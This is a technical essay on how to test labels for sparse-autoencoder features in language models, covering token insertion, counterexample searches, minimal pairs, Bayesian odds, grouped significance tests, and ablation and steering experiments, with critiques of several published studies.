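Another automatic method takes the words that a feature seems to respond to and inserts them into text where the broader label doesn't apply. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used it on features that seem to track reasoning.

They found their candidates by comparing the model's activations on ordinary web text and on chain-of-thought text, in which a model writes out the steps towards an answer. For each feature, they took the highest activation in each 64-token text and calculated Cohen's $d$:

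$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average over texts and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. Up to 100 of the highest-scoring features were kept in each of 22 configurations, which differ in model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking method.

A high $d$ doesn't show that a feature tracks reasoning, because chain-of-thought text is also full of words like "wait" and "first". Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect SAE features for such words. Suppose that reasoning text produces a fixed cue along one direction, and varied content of overall size $b$ spread evenly over $m$ other directions. An SAE that penalises activity with strength $\lambda$ shrinks every entry by $\lambda/2$ and sets the small ones to zero. A strong cue survives almost intact, but the varied content consists of many small entries, most of which disappear.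 The expected share of its squared size that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

For example, this limit is 48% for 100 directions but 0.3% for 900 when $\lambda/b = 0.2$. Ma and colleagues offer this as motivation for the experiments, not as a full account of SAE training. It assumes that the content has no common part that the SAE could represent with a single direction.

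Researchers tested the candidates by inserting words that strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. They tried eight insertion methods, including putting three words at the front, scattering them, and adding a common two-word phrase. They then compared 500 texts with the insertion to 500 without, and classified each feature by whichever method had the largest effect.

| Class | Effect of insertion | Share of features in the 14 main configurations |
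|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \ge 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \le d < 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \le d < 0.5$, $p < 0.05$ | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$ or $p \ge 0.05$ | 10–55% |

The first three classes add up to the paper's main figure, the share of features that were sensitive to the inserted words. This share ranged from 45% to 90% across these 14 configurations, and from 43% to 96% when the other eight are included. In Gemma-2-2B, only 1% or 2% of the features were in the top class, so the models differ a lot in how strongly a few words can drive these features.

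The experiment has no control in which the researchers insert unrelated words, and some features may respond to any disruption of the text. In the one configuration with a breakdown by method, putting words at the front had the largest effect for 69.7% of the features, and three unrelated words there might have some effect too. Inserting words from another feature's list would measure that effect. Picking the best of eight methods is probably not a serious problem. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so chance alone would rarely produce 0.2, even in eight attempts.

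A feature can also be sensitive to words when its broader label is right. If we inserted three French words into an English text, a feature for French would probably become active and count as token-driven, but "French text" would still be a good label. Similarly, a feature for reasoning might respond to "therefore" because the word is good evidence of reasoning, so the size of the response matters. In one configuration, inserting words raised the mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, less than half of the 144.2 on reasoning text. The inserted words therefore reproduced some of the high activations, but activation on the typical text stayed well below the level for reasoning text.

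### Counterexamples to the reasoning label

After insertion, 364 context-dependent features remained in the 14 main configurations. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 from each configuration, 248 in total. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top words and activating texts, and it proposed a label for the pattern. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample to the label "reasoning": ordinary text that contains the pattern, and paraphrases of the reasoning texts that leave the pattern out.

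Ordinary text counted as a valid counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each were valid. It then judged that none of the 248 features was a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of them. It reached the same verdict for all 126 features tested in the other eight configurations.

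Some of the individual cases are convincing. One feature was active on "I" in "First, I need to", with an activation of about 677 both in reasoning text and in passages with no arithmetic, such as "First, I need to wipe the table". It was inactive on "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", which begins a correct arithmetic solution without the phrase. These results are good evidence for the label "*First, I need to*".

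Other counterexamples are poor tests. One text that Gemini counted as non-reasoning begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated" and goes on to work out how to check them. This is practical reasoning, so activity on it is compatible with the reasoning label. Some paraphrases remove the reasoning they were meant to preserve. One replaced a passage that planned an answer about the ethics of AI with a flat statement that the risks are greatest when collecting data, and a reasoning feature could correctly be inactive on that statement. Several of the printed texts also have asterisks around every trigger word. If the asterisks were there when the model ran, the inputs differed by more than the chosen words.

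The study also has no positive control, meaning a feature known to deserve its label. Without one, we can't tell how often the procedure would reject a good label. The search gives a feature many chances to fail. Suppose a feature behaves correctly on 90% of the texts that Gemini writes. If the attempts are independent, 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample will produce at least three valid ones of each kind about 79% of the time. The verdict might still be favourable, since Gemini bases it on all the evidence, but we don't know whether it would be.

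The speed of the search is more informative than the count of zero. In the paper's statistics on this step, 75% of the features needed no more than two rounds, or ten attempts of each kind. The feature in the example would fail that quickly only about 0.5% of the time. Most of the tested features therefore seem to be much less reliable than that, at least if Gemini's texts are fair tests. (These statistics cover 153 features, and the paper doesn't explain the difference from 248.)

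Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that they selected by comparing activations. They say their results don't rule out features that respond to a mixture of trigger words and reasoning, or reasoning that is spread across many features. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, which shows that high activation on chain-of-thought text is weak support for a reasoning label but doesn't show that SAEs lack reasoning features.

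### What steering did to the reasoning features

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with the top three features from one layer. They added each feature's direction at twice its highest activation on reasoning text, then gave the model 30 competition math problems (AIME 2024) and a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA Diamond). The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
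|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |

The abstract calls these "minimal changes", which fits only feature 578. Feature 1053 cut the GPQA score by almost two thirds, and feature 0 cut it by nearly half. Feature 0 also reduced correct answers on AIME from eight to three. The main text's phrase, "minimal changes or degradations", is more accurate.

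These drops in accuracy don't show that the features are involved in reasoning. Random guessing would get about 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so a score of 13.6% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Strong steering in almost any direction can cause this, and the experiment doesn't include a random direction of the same size for comparison. Ma and colleagues treat the steering results as supplementary and argue that accuracy on these benchmarks is a poor guide to what a feature represents. Nothing in the table contradicts this, but a reader of the abstract would wrongly think that steering had almost no effect.

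### When one model writes the label, the test and the verdict

SAGE used GPT-5 for every step, and the search for counterexamples used Gemini 3 Pro in the same way. Using one model throughout is convenient, but a mistake at one step can easily go uncorrected at the next. A model that labels a feature "legal topics" will tend to test it with typical legal sentences, many of which will contain "court". The rival label, that the feature responds to the word "court", then passes the same tests, but nobody has considered it. The model may also stretch the wording of its own label to fit a surprising result. If it is told to find counterexamples, it may instead be too ready to count a bad paraphrase as a success.

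Someone who hasn't seen the activations should check which properties each test text has. For the court feature, they would record whether the text is about law and whether it contains "court". A language model from a different developer could do most of this, with people checking a separate sample of each kind of text. Separate samples are needed because model-written edits can be much better in some settings than others, as with the English and Serbian paraphrases.

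Once the predictions are in a table and the activation threshold is fixed, a simple program can decide between the labels without a language model by counting how many of each label's predictions were correct. The language model can still suggest a new label when none of them fits, but that label should then be tested on new inputs.

Planted features are the best check on the whole system. In one test, a short program replaces the network's activations with 8 at every "court" and 0 everywhere else, and a good system should arrive at the label "the word *court*". It should also find the topic label for a function that is active on texts that people have marked as legal, and accept no label for a function that returns random values. For the reasoning study, the planted feature could be active on passages that people have marked as reasoning, whatever their wording. If the procedure rejected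 that feature too, its rejection of the 248 real ones would be much weaker evidence against them.

Fresh inputs are necessary because repeatedly revising a label can fit it too closely to the words already tried. One of SAGE's labels for a Qwen3-4B feature covers "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster". The feature might respond to the first three words in particular, or to the letters "mst" followed by "r" or "a". Testing "hamstrung" and "Amstrad" would help to decide, because the feature should be inactive on both if it responds only to those three words, and active on both if it responds to the letter pattern.

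## Scoring the pairs and weighing one label against another

Random texts rarely expose a wrong label. Huang and colleagues showed this with their imaginary neuron that ignores "2001" despite its label. If a share $p$ of texts contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the GPT-4 test's five random texts does is

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

This is only 4.9% even if $p$ is 0.01. If $p$ is 0.001, a tester would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95% chance of finding the failure. Writing inputs to fit the label exposes the failure immediately, since about half of those inputs would contain "2001".

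Their audit of 300 labels found such failures in real neurons. Besides the two shares given earlier (64% and 50%), they calculated an F1 score for each label, which combines the two, and it averaged 0.56. All 300 labels came from the 0.6% of labels that scored at least 0.8 on the GPT-4 test, which measures the correlation between a neuron's real activations and the ones GPT-4 predicts from the label. Pairing the labels with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so the labels carried information. But a higher GPT-4 score didn't go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), perhaps partly because all the GPT-4 scores were between 0.8 and 1.

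Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used these neurons as their labels suggested. In an interchange test, the model processes "The year after 2023 is" while the neurons keep the values they had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons encode the year, the model should output 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so better labels could have led the researchers to them.

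Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, trace the gap between the GPT-4 scores and the F1 scores to the choice of texts. They made correct labels too broad by randomly doubling the number of inputs each one covered, then checked whether the score fell. Correlation over a representative sample fell for 99.9% of units. When half the sample came from the most strongly activating inputs, as in the GPT-4 test, correlation fell for only 60%.

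### Scoring a single pair

For pair $i$, let $x_i$ be the original sentence and $x_i'$ the edited one. The within-pair difference is

$$d_i = a(x_i) - a(x_i')$$

where $a$ is the activation at the read position. The table shows invented results for six pairs, each from a different template. The edit replaces "trial" with "match", and the read position is "court".

| Template | After "trial" | After "match" | Difference |
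|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The label "legal topics" predicts a drop in activation, while "the word *court*" predicts hardly any change. To count matches, the tester needs a threshold $\theta$ and counts pair $i$ as a drop if $d_i > \theta$. Five of the six pairs show a drop with a threshold of 1, but only one does with a threshold of 5, so the same activations can support either label depending on the threshold.

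This is why the tester should fix the threshold before seeing the results. One reasonable rule is half the feature's average activation on control sentences, where both labels predict activity. If that average is 6, the threshold is 3 and four pairs show a drop. Reporting the count at a few other thresholds also helps, because a result that changes between thresholds of 2 and 4 is much weaker than one that doesn't.

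The match share of label $L$ is the proportion of pairs on which its prediction was right:

$$m_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\text{result}_i = \text{prediction}_{L,i}\}$$

The topic label is right on 4 of the 6 discriminating pairs, and the word label is right on 2. The score should include only discriminating pairs. If the tester added 94 ordinary sentences on which both labels were right, the scores would become 98% and 96%, and the two labels would look almost equally good.

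A label that is too narrow can still score well, as in SAGE's tests. Oikarinen and colleagues found this weakness in a related score, the average activation on inputs that fit the label minus the average on inputs that don't. When they removed half of a correct label's inputs, this score fell for only 60% of units. To check whether "criminal trials" is too narrow, the tester could replace "criminal trial" with "patent hearing" rather than with "match".

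### From matches to odds

A match share doesn't show how strongly the results favour one label over another. For that, each label has to give a probability for each result. Suppose the edited sentences replace "court" with other legal words. Label $A$, "legal topics", gives activity on them a probability of 0.9, and label $B$, "the word *court*", gives it 0.1. By Bayes' rule, an active result multiplies the odds of $A$ against $B$ by

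$$\frac{P(\text{active}\mid A)}{P(\text{active}\mid B)} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9$$

and an inactive result multiplies them by

$$\frac{1-0.9}{1-0.1} = \frac{1}{9}$$

If the results are independent given the label, their probabilities multiply, and so do these ratios. After $k$ active results in $n$ pairs, the odds have changed by a factor of

$$9^{k}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{n-k} = 9^{\,2k-n}$$

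Three results for $A$ and one against give $9^2 = 81$. If the two labels were equally likely at first and one of them is right, $A$ now has a probability of 81/82, or about 99%.

The answer depends on the assumed probabilities, as the table shows.

| $P(\text{active}\mid A)$ | $P(\text{active}\mid B)$ | Three for $A$, one against | Two for $A$, two against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 | 1 |
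| 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 69 | 7.7 |

The last row describes a feature that often stays inactive even when its label is right. An inactive result is then only weak evidence against $A$, so even an equal split favours $A$. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found such features in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write new texts like those that activate a feature, without showing it any label. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts. The texts don't seem to be the cause, because human raters called 79% of those that didn't activate the feature indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% for real activating text.

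The tester can estimate the first probability from control sentences. If the feature is active on 18 of 20 sentences where every label predicts activity, 0.9 is a reasonable estimate. No label should get a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because a single bad sentence could then rule it out permanently.

### Why pairs from one template are not independent

The court set described earlier has three templates, each with four legal events. Swapping each event for a non-legal one gives twelve pairs. If all twelve favoured the topic label and were independent, the odds in its favour would rise by a factor of $9^{12}$, or about 280 billion. That is far too large for three sentences with a few words changed. If the four pairs in a template always agree, they provide only as much evidence as one pair, and the factor is $9^3 = 729$.

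Most cases fall between these extremes. With $m$ pairs per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between results in the same template, $n$ pairs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For twelve pairs in groups of four and a correlation of 0.6, this is 4.3.

Evaluations of language models face the same problem when many questions share a passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measures the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and accounting for the shared passages raised it to 1.34. The questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

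A large set of minimal pairs can come from a small number of patterns. *BLiMP* (2019) contains 67,000 grammatical pairs, generated from 67 patterns with 1,000 pairs each. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that a very simple rule can solve many of these patterns. Four of the six for subject–verb agreement put the subject right next to the verb, so a program that knows only which words tend to follow each other could pass them, no matter how many pairs each pattern generated.

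The choice of words matters too. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) revisits a thought experiment in which two researchers compare people's performance on nouns and verbs, each using their own random word list. They find statistically significant differences in opposite directions because both treat a few words as if they were the whole language. Two testers who choose different legal events could disagree about the court feature for the same reason.

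### A paired test grouped by template

The simplest safe analysis is to average the differences within each template and treat each average as one observation. The six differences in the table have a mean of 3.6 and a standard error of 0.74. The 95% confidence interval, from 1.7 to 5.5, excludes zero, so the results count against a pure word label. But the feature kept 38% of its average activation after "match", which a strict topic label doesn't predict.

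If we first subtract within each pair, we remove variation unrelated to the edit, such as the spread from 4.8 to 7.1 in the "trial" column. This helps more when the two activations in a pair rise and fall together more closely. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, for comparisons between language models, paired analysis can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired analysis can.

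With so few templates, a sign-flip test avoids assumptions about how the differences are distributed. If the edit had no systematic effect, each template's average would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Six positive averages out of six would then have a probability of $1/2^6$, or 1.6%, and a two-sided test gives 3.1%. With three templates, the one-sided probability can't fall below 12.5%, however many pairs they contain, so adding templates helps more than adding words to the existing ones.

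When templates contribute unequal numbers of pairs, Miller gives a standard error that allows for the grouping:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(d_{i,c}-\bar d)(d_{j,c}-\bar d)}$$

Here $c$ runs over templates, $i$ and $j$ over the pairs in each, and $\bar d$ is the overall mean. When pairs in a template deviate from $\bar d$ in the same direction, they increase the sum. This formula needs a few dozen templates to be reliable. Alternatively, the tester can resample whole templates many times and see how much the mean varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. For sentiment and negation, the tester can calculate the three contrasts in each template and use them in place of $d_i$.

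### Testing many features or labels

A test with a 5% error rate will produce about 819 false positives across 16,384 features that don't have the property. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that the usual ways of checking features, including interventions, don't solve this problem.

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, so twenty features need a result below 0.25% each. A one-directional sign-flip test can reach that only with nine or more templates. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

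$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{K}\,\alpha$$

and accepts the first $k$ results. Under standard conditions, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted results below $\alpha$.

The tester should state which tests the correction covers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares features with random controls in 25 layers of one model. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 24 layers passed, and the one that failed had a p-value of 0.047. That layer would have passed if the correction had covered only these 25 tests, because the largest p-value only has to be 5% or less, so the correction presumably covered other experiments as well.

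Adding rival labels has a similar effect on the odds. If a tester tries forty wrong labels, one of them is much more likely to beat the right label by chance. A label that the tester thinks of after seeing the results should start with low odds and needs to be tested on new pairs.

Those pairs should come from templates that the tester has held out. A random split of the pairs would put near copies of the same sentence on both sides, so a label fitted to one half would pass on the other. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits its data, using 60% to train the SAE, 20% to interpret its features and 20% to test interventions. A label tester could likewise choose the wording and the threshold on one set of templates and do the final count on another.

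Besides the planted function that returns random values, other things that shouldn't have a label are useful checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to pictures of people. It warns that interpretability methods, including SAEs, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses random directions and scrambled features as controls. If "legal topics" wins on a random direction as often as on the real feature, the pairs or the scoring are flawed.

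### Using the size of the activation

A threshold discards the size of the activation. After "match", the activation was 0.4 in template 1 and 2.6 in template 6, yet both count as a full match for the topic label. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on the actual activations were somewhat better than thresholded ones at picking the right label for units whose function was known. Correlation scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for F1.

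To use the size of the activation in the odds, each label has to predict a value. Suppose the topic label predicts 0 after "match", the word label predicts 6, and the activations vary around the prediction with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2. If this variation follows a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio for the topic label is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(a-6)^2-(a-0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The ratio is 49 for an activation of 0.4 but only 1.8 for 2.6, so the clear result now counts for far more than the borderline one. However, a normal distribution describes real SAE activations badly, because they include many exact zeros and a few very large values. Capping the ratio for each pair, at 20 for example, prevents one odd sentence from determining the outcome.

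### Choosing the next pair

When several labels are still plausible, some pairs are much more useful than others. The standard measure is expected information gain. The uncertainty about the labels is their entropy, $H = -\sum_L P(L)\log_2 P(L)$, in bits. The gain from a pair is the current entropy minus the average entropy after seeing the result $r$:

$$\text{gain} = H - \sum_{r} P(r)\,H(\text{labels}\mid r)$$

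In this example, three labels start out equally likely: "the word *court*", "legal topics" and "*court* in legal text". Every pair starts from a legal sentence containing "court", and the feature's activation either drops or does not. If a label is correct, the result it predicts has a probability of 0.9.

| Edit | Labels that predict a drop | Gain at the start | Gain after a drop on the first edit |
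|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the legal context with tennis | legal topics; *court* in legal text | 0.48 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Replace "court" with "tribunal" | the word *court*; *court* in legal text | 0.48 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Replace "Monday" with "Tuesday" | none | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The first two edits are equally useful at the start. If the tester tries the tennis edit and sees a drop, the probability of the word label falls to 5%, and the other two rise to 47% each. A second tennis pair would then add little, while the "tribunal" edit would separate the two remaining labels. A drop on that edit would raise "*court* in legal text" to 82%, and no drop would raise "legal topics" to 89%.

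The "Monday" edit is useful as a control even though its gain is zero. The formula also assumes that one of the listed labels is right, so it doesn't count the value of a sentence that might show they are all wrong.

Researchers have used the same idea to compare models of human perception. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated images that two neural networks classified differently, such as one that network $A$ saw as a 7 and network $B$ as a 3, then asked people what they saw. A simplified form of their score for an image $x$ is

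$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7\mid x),\; p_B(3\mid x)\,\}$$

The score is high only if both networks are confident and disagree, so the human answer must count against at least one of them. Sometimes it counted against both, because people saw no digit. Golan and colleagues describe expected information gain as the ideal criterion but found it hard to calculate for deep networks. With a few labels and a prediction table, it can be calculated in a few lines of code.

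The method also works for sentences. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and compared the answers with the preferences of nine language models. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models' accuracy didn't differ significantly. On pairs chosen because two models disagreed, many differences appeared. The researchers also changed words automatically to make the models disagree more, which separated the models even better but produced sentences like "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". In a feature test, such a sentence would add an unwanted rival label, "strange text".

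### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Testers often look at the results as they arrive and stop once a label is clearly ahead. This invalidates an ordinary significance test, because each look is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this for experiments that intervene on a network. The method replaces the usual confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ for the true average $\mu$ such that

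$$P(\mu \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1-\delta$$

The experimenter can therefore stop at any point. This guarantee needn't require many extra runs. In one test on GPT-2 small, Asiaee checked whether restoring the activations of 13 attention heads recovered at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour on a task about names. Confirming this took 102 runs with a sequence that adapts to the variation in the data, and 1,875 with a simpler one. Because the method works for any score between 0 and 1, it should also work for a label's match share, with each whole template treated as one observation.

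Choosing informative pairs biases the match share because it makes hard cases more common than in the original set. Asiaee corrects for this by drawing some inputs from the original distribution and giving less weight to inputs the search favours. The odds between two labels don't need this correction, as long as the choice of the next pair depends only on earlier results.

The tester can also stop early without invalidating the odds. If label $B$ is right and its probabilities are accurate, the chance that the likelihood ratio for $A$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, however long the test runs. For a ratio of 81, that is about 1.2%. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this kind of guarantee an e-process, and *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) examines when one can be written as a likelihood ratio. The guarantee fails if the tester counts four pairs from one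 template as four independent results.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) tests SAE features with e-processes, which accumulate evidence from paired runs of the model with and without the feature ablated. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then corrects for the number of features. On a task about names, using GPT-2 small, the method accepted 6 of 89 candidates, while an earlier method accepted none on the same data. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task.

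This test measures whether the model needs a feature for a task, not which label is right. A feature for the word "court" and a feature for legal topics could both be necessary to complete a sentence about a trial, so both would pass. The 83 candidates that the test didn't accept may also have good input labels, because a feature can track a property that the model doesn't need for that task.

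## Adding ablation and steering to the pairs

Activation pairs can show that a feature responds to negation, but they can't show that the model uses the feature to work out what a negated sentence means. Ablation and steering can provide evidence of that, because they change the feature's activation while the text stays the same. A label such as "detects negation and reverses the sentiment of what follows" describes both what activates the feature and what effect it has, so it has to pass both kinds of test. As before, the results for the film and court sentences are invented.

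### Editing one feature

Write $h$ for the model's own numbers at one token, $z$ for the feature activations that the SAE computes from them, and $D$ for the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The SAE never rebuilds $h$ exactly, so

$$h = b + Dz + e$$

where $b$ is a constant and $e$ is the reconstruction error. To change the activations from $z$ to $z'$, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error:

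$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z'-z)$$

Ablating a single feature with activation $z_i$ and direction $d_i$ gives $h' = h - z_i d_i$. Steering it by an amount $c$ gives $h' = h + c\,d_i$.

A simpler program would replace $h$ with $b + Dz'$, which also throws away $e$. That loss can be large. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so as much as 35% may have been in the error. Suppose an output measure is 5.0 in a normal run, 3.8 when the program substitutes the unedited reconstruction, and 3.6 when it also sets the feature to zero. Comparing 3.6 with 5.0 makes the feature look important, but the feature accounts for only 0.2 of the 1.4 drop.

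The error-preserving edit also provides a way to check the code. If the feature is inactive at every edited token, then $z_i = 0$ and ablation should leave the output identical, so any difference means the code has a bug.

Keeping $e$ doesn't guarantee that $h'$ resembles anything the model would produce on real text. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore suggest using replacement values that occur naturally, comparing the edit with others of the same size, and checking outputs the edit should not affect.

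### Predictions for the film sentences

A simple way to measure the effect on the film sentences is to compare how likely the model is to continue with "I recommend it" and with "I do not":

$$R = \log P(\text{I recommend it} \mid \text{sentence}) - \log P(\text{I do not} \mid \text{sentence})$$

A higher $R$ means a more favourable verdict on the film. Ablating a negation feature should make the model treat "not good" more like "good" and "not bad" more like "bad". Ablating a feature for negative overall sentiment should raise $R$ wherever the sentence is negative. The table gives the predicted change in $R$ for each ablation.

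| Sentence | Ablate negation | Ablate negative sentiment | Steer with negation | Steer with negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good. | none | none | down | down |
| The film was bad. | none | up | up | down or none |
| The film was not good. | up | up | unclear | down or none |
| The film was not bad. | down | none | unclear | down |

Ablation on "bad" and "not bad" can separate the two labels, but ablation on "not good" can't, because both labels predict a rise in $R$. Steering on "good" barely separates them, since added negation and added negative sentiment should both lower $R$. On "bad", added negation should raise $R$, while added negative sentiment should lower it or leave it unchanged. The effect of steering is harder to predict when the sentence already contains a negation, because strengthening the negation could act like a firmer "not" or like a double negative.

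We can use the same sentences to identify a feature for negative words. Ablating it should raise $R$ for "bad", lower $R$ for "not bad", and leave $R$ unchanged for "not good".

These predictions depend on several assumptions:

- The edit comes before the model has finished using the feature. In Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues found that negation affected the last token in layers 22 to 25, so ablating a feature at "not" in layer 30 might do nothing even if the model had relied on negation earlier.
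- The feature carries most of the model's information about negation.
- Without that information, the model treats "not good" like "good" and not like a sentence with a word missing.
- The model already ranks the four sentences sensibly before any edit.

The program should also edit the feature only at the tokens of the film sentence. Otherwise, ablating a negation feature could change how the model handles the "not" in "I do not".

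To get a clear result for a negation feature, we might compare ablating it with ablating a control feature that is active on the same sentences and changes $h$ by a similar amount.

| Sentence | $R$ before | Negation feature ablated | Control feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good. | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| The film was bad. | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.2 |
| The film was not good. | −1.6 | 0.9 | −1.3 |
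| The film was not bad. | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The control is needed because general damage can look like the predicted effect. A damaged model has weaker preferences, so $R$ moves towards zero, rising for "not good" and falling for "not bad", as the negation label also predicts. Half the difference between the changes on those two sentences measures the size of the effect, which is $(2.5+1.9)/2 = 2.2$ for the negation feature and $(0.3+0.2)/2 = 0.25$ for the control. Ablating the negation feature also changes the sign of $R$ on both sentences, which damage alone is unlikely to do.

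### What each combination of results supports

The table lists the possible outcomes for a label that includes both an input claim and an output claim. "Yes" means the result matched the label and exceeded the control.

| Activation pairs | Ablation | Steering | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Both claims have support on inputs like these. |
| yes | yes | no | The input claim has support, and the model depends on the feature here. The steering may have been too weak or at the wrong token. |
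| yes | no | yes | The input claim has support, and the direction can change the output. Nothing shows that the model normally relies on it. |
| yes | no | no | Only the input claim has support. |
| no | yes | yes or no | The feature affects the output as claimed, but the input claim is wrong. |
| no | no | yes | The direction is useful for steering. The label doesn't describe the feature's normal role. |
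| no | no | no | The label has no support. |

If an intervention doesn't have the predicted effect, the tester should record whether it had no effect or the opposite one. If ablating a supposed negation feature makes the model's output for "not good" more negative, that is strong evidence against the claim about how the feature affects the output. If ablation changes nothing, another feature may have produced the same effect.

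Even three matches don't establish how the model computes the answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a mechanism. For stronger evidence, they want tests of other ways the edit could have changed the output.

### A test on 13 kinds of grammatical error

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, by Hardy and Padó (May 2026), combines pairs and ablation on a much larger scale. The question was whether models have features that detect ungrammatical sentences and make them less probable. The experiment used BLiMP's pairs for 13 grammatical phenomena and six models: GPT-2 small, three sizes of Gemma-3 and two of Qwen3.5. (The paper's text says five models, but it lists six and reports results for all of them.)

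For each feature, Hardy and Padó averaged the difference in activation between the ungrammatical and the grammatical sentence over all pairs and tokens. They took the features with the largest differences as candidates, 15 per layer in GPT-2. They then ran each sentence through the SAE three times: with no features changed, with the candidates set to zero, and with an equal number of random features set to zero. Because the unchanged run also goes through the SAE, reconstruction error can't by itself produce a difference between runs.

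They required three results at once:

- **Effect on errors:** ablating the candidates makes the ungrammatical sentences more probable, and by more than ablating random features does.
- **Stability:** the log-probability of the grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 and doesn't differ significantly from the random control.
- **Selectivity:** the ablation favours the ungrammatical sentences over the grammatical ones, again by more than the control does.

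The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each requirement, including the significance tests, in at least one of the four layers tested. The last column shows how many met all three requirements in the same layer.

| Model | Effect on errors | Stability | Selectivity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
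| Gemma-3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Only one phenomenon in one model passed every test, and the paper doesn't identify it. Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 failed in a typical way. Ablating the candidates raised the log-probability of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, but also raised that of the grammatical ones by 0.23. The candidates were more active on errors, so an activation test alone would have supported the label "grammatical error". The ablation suggests instead that they affect the probability the model assigns to sentences in general.

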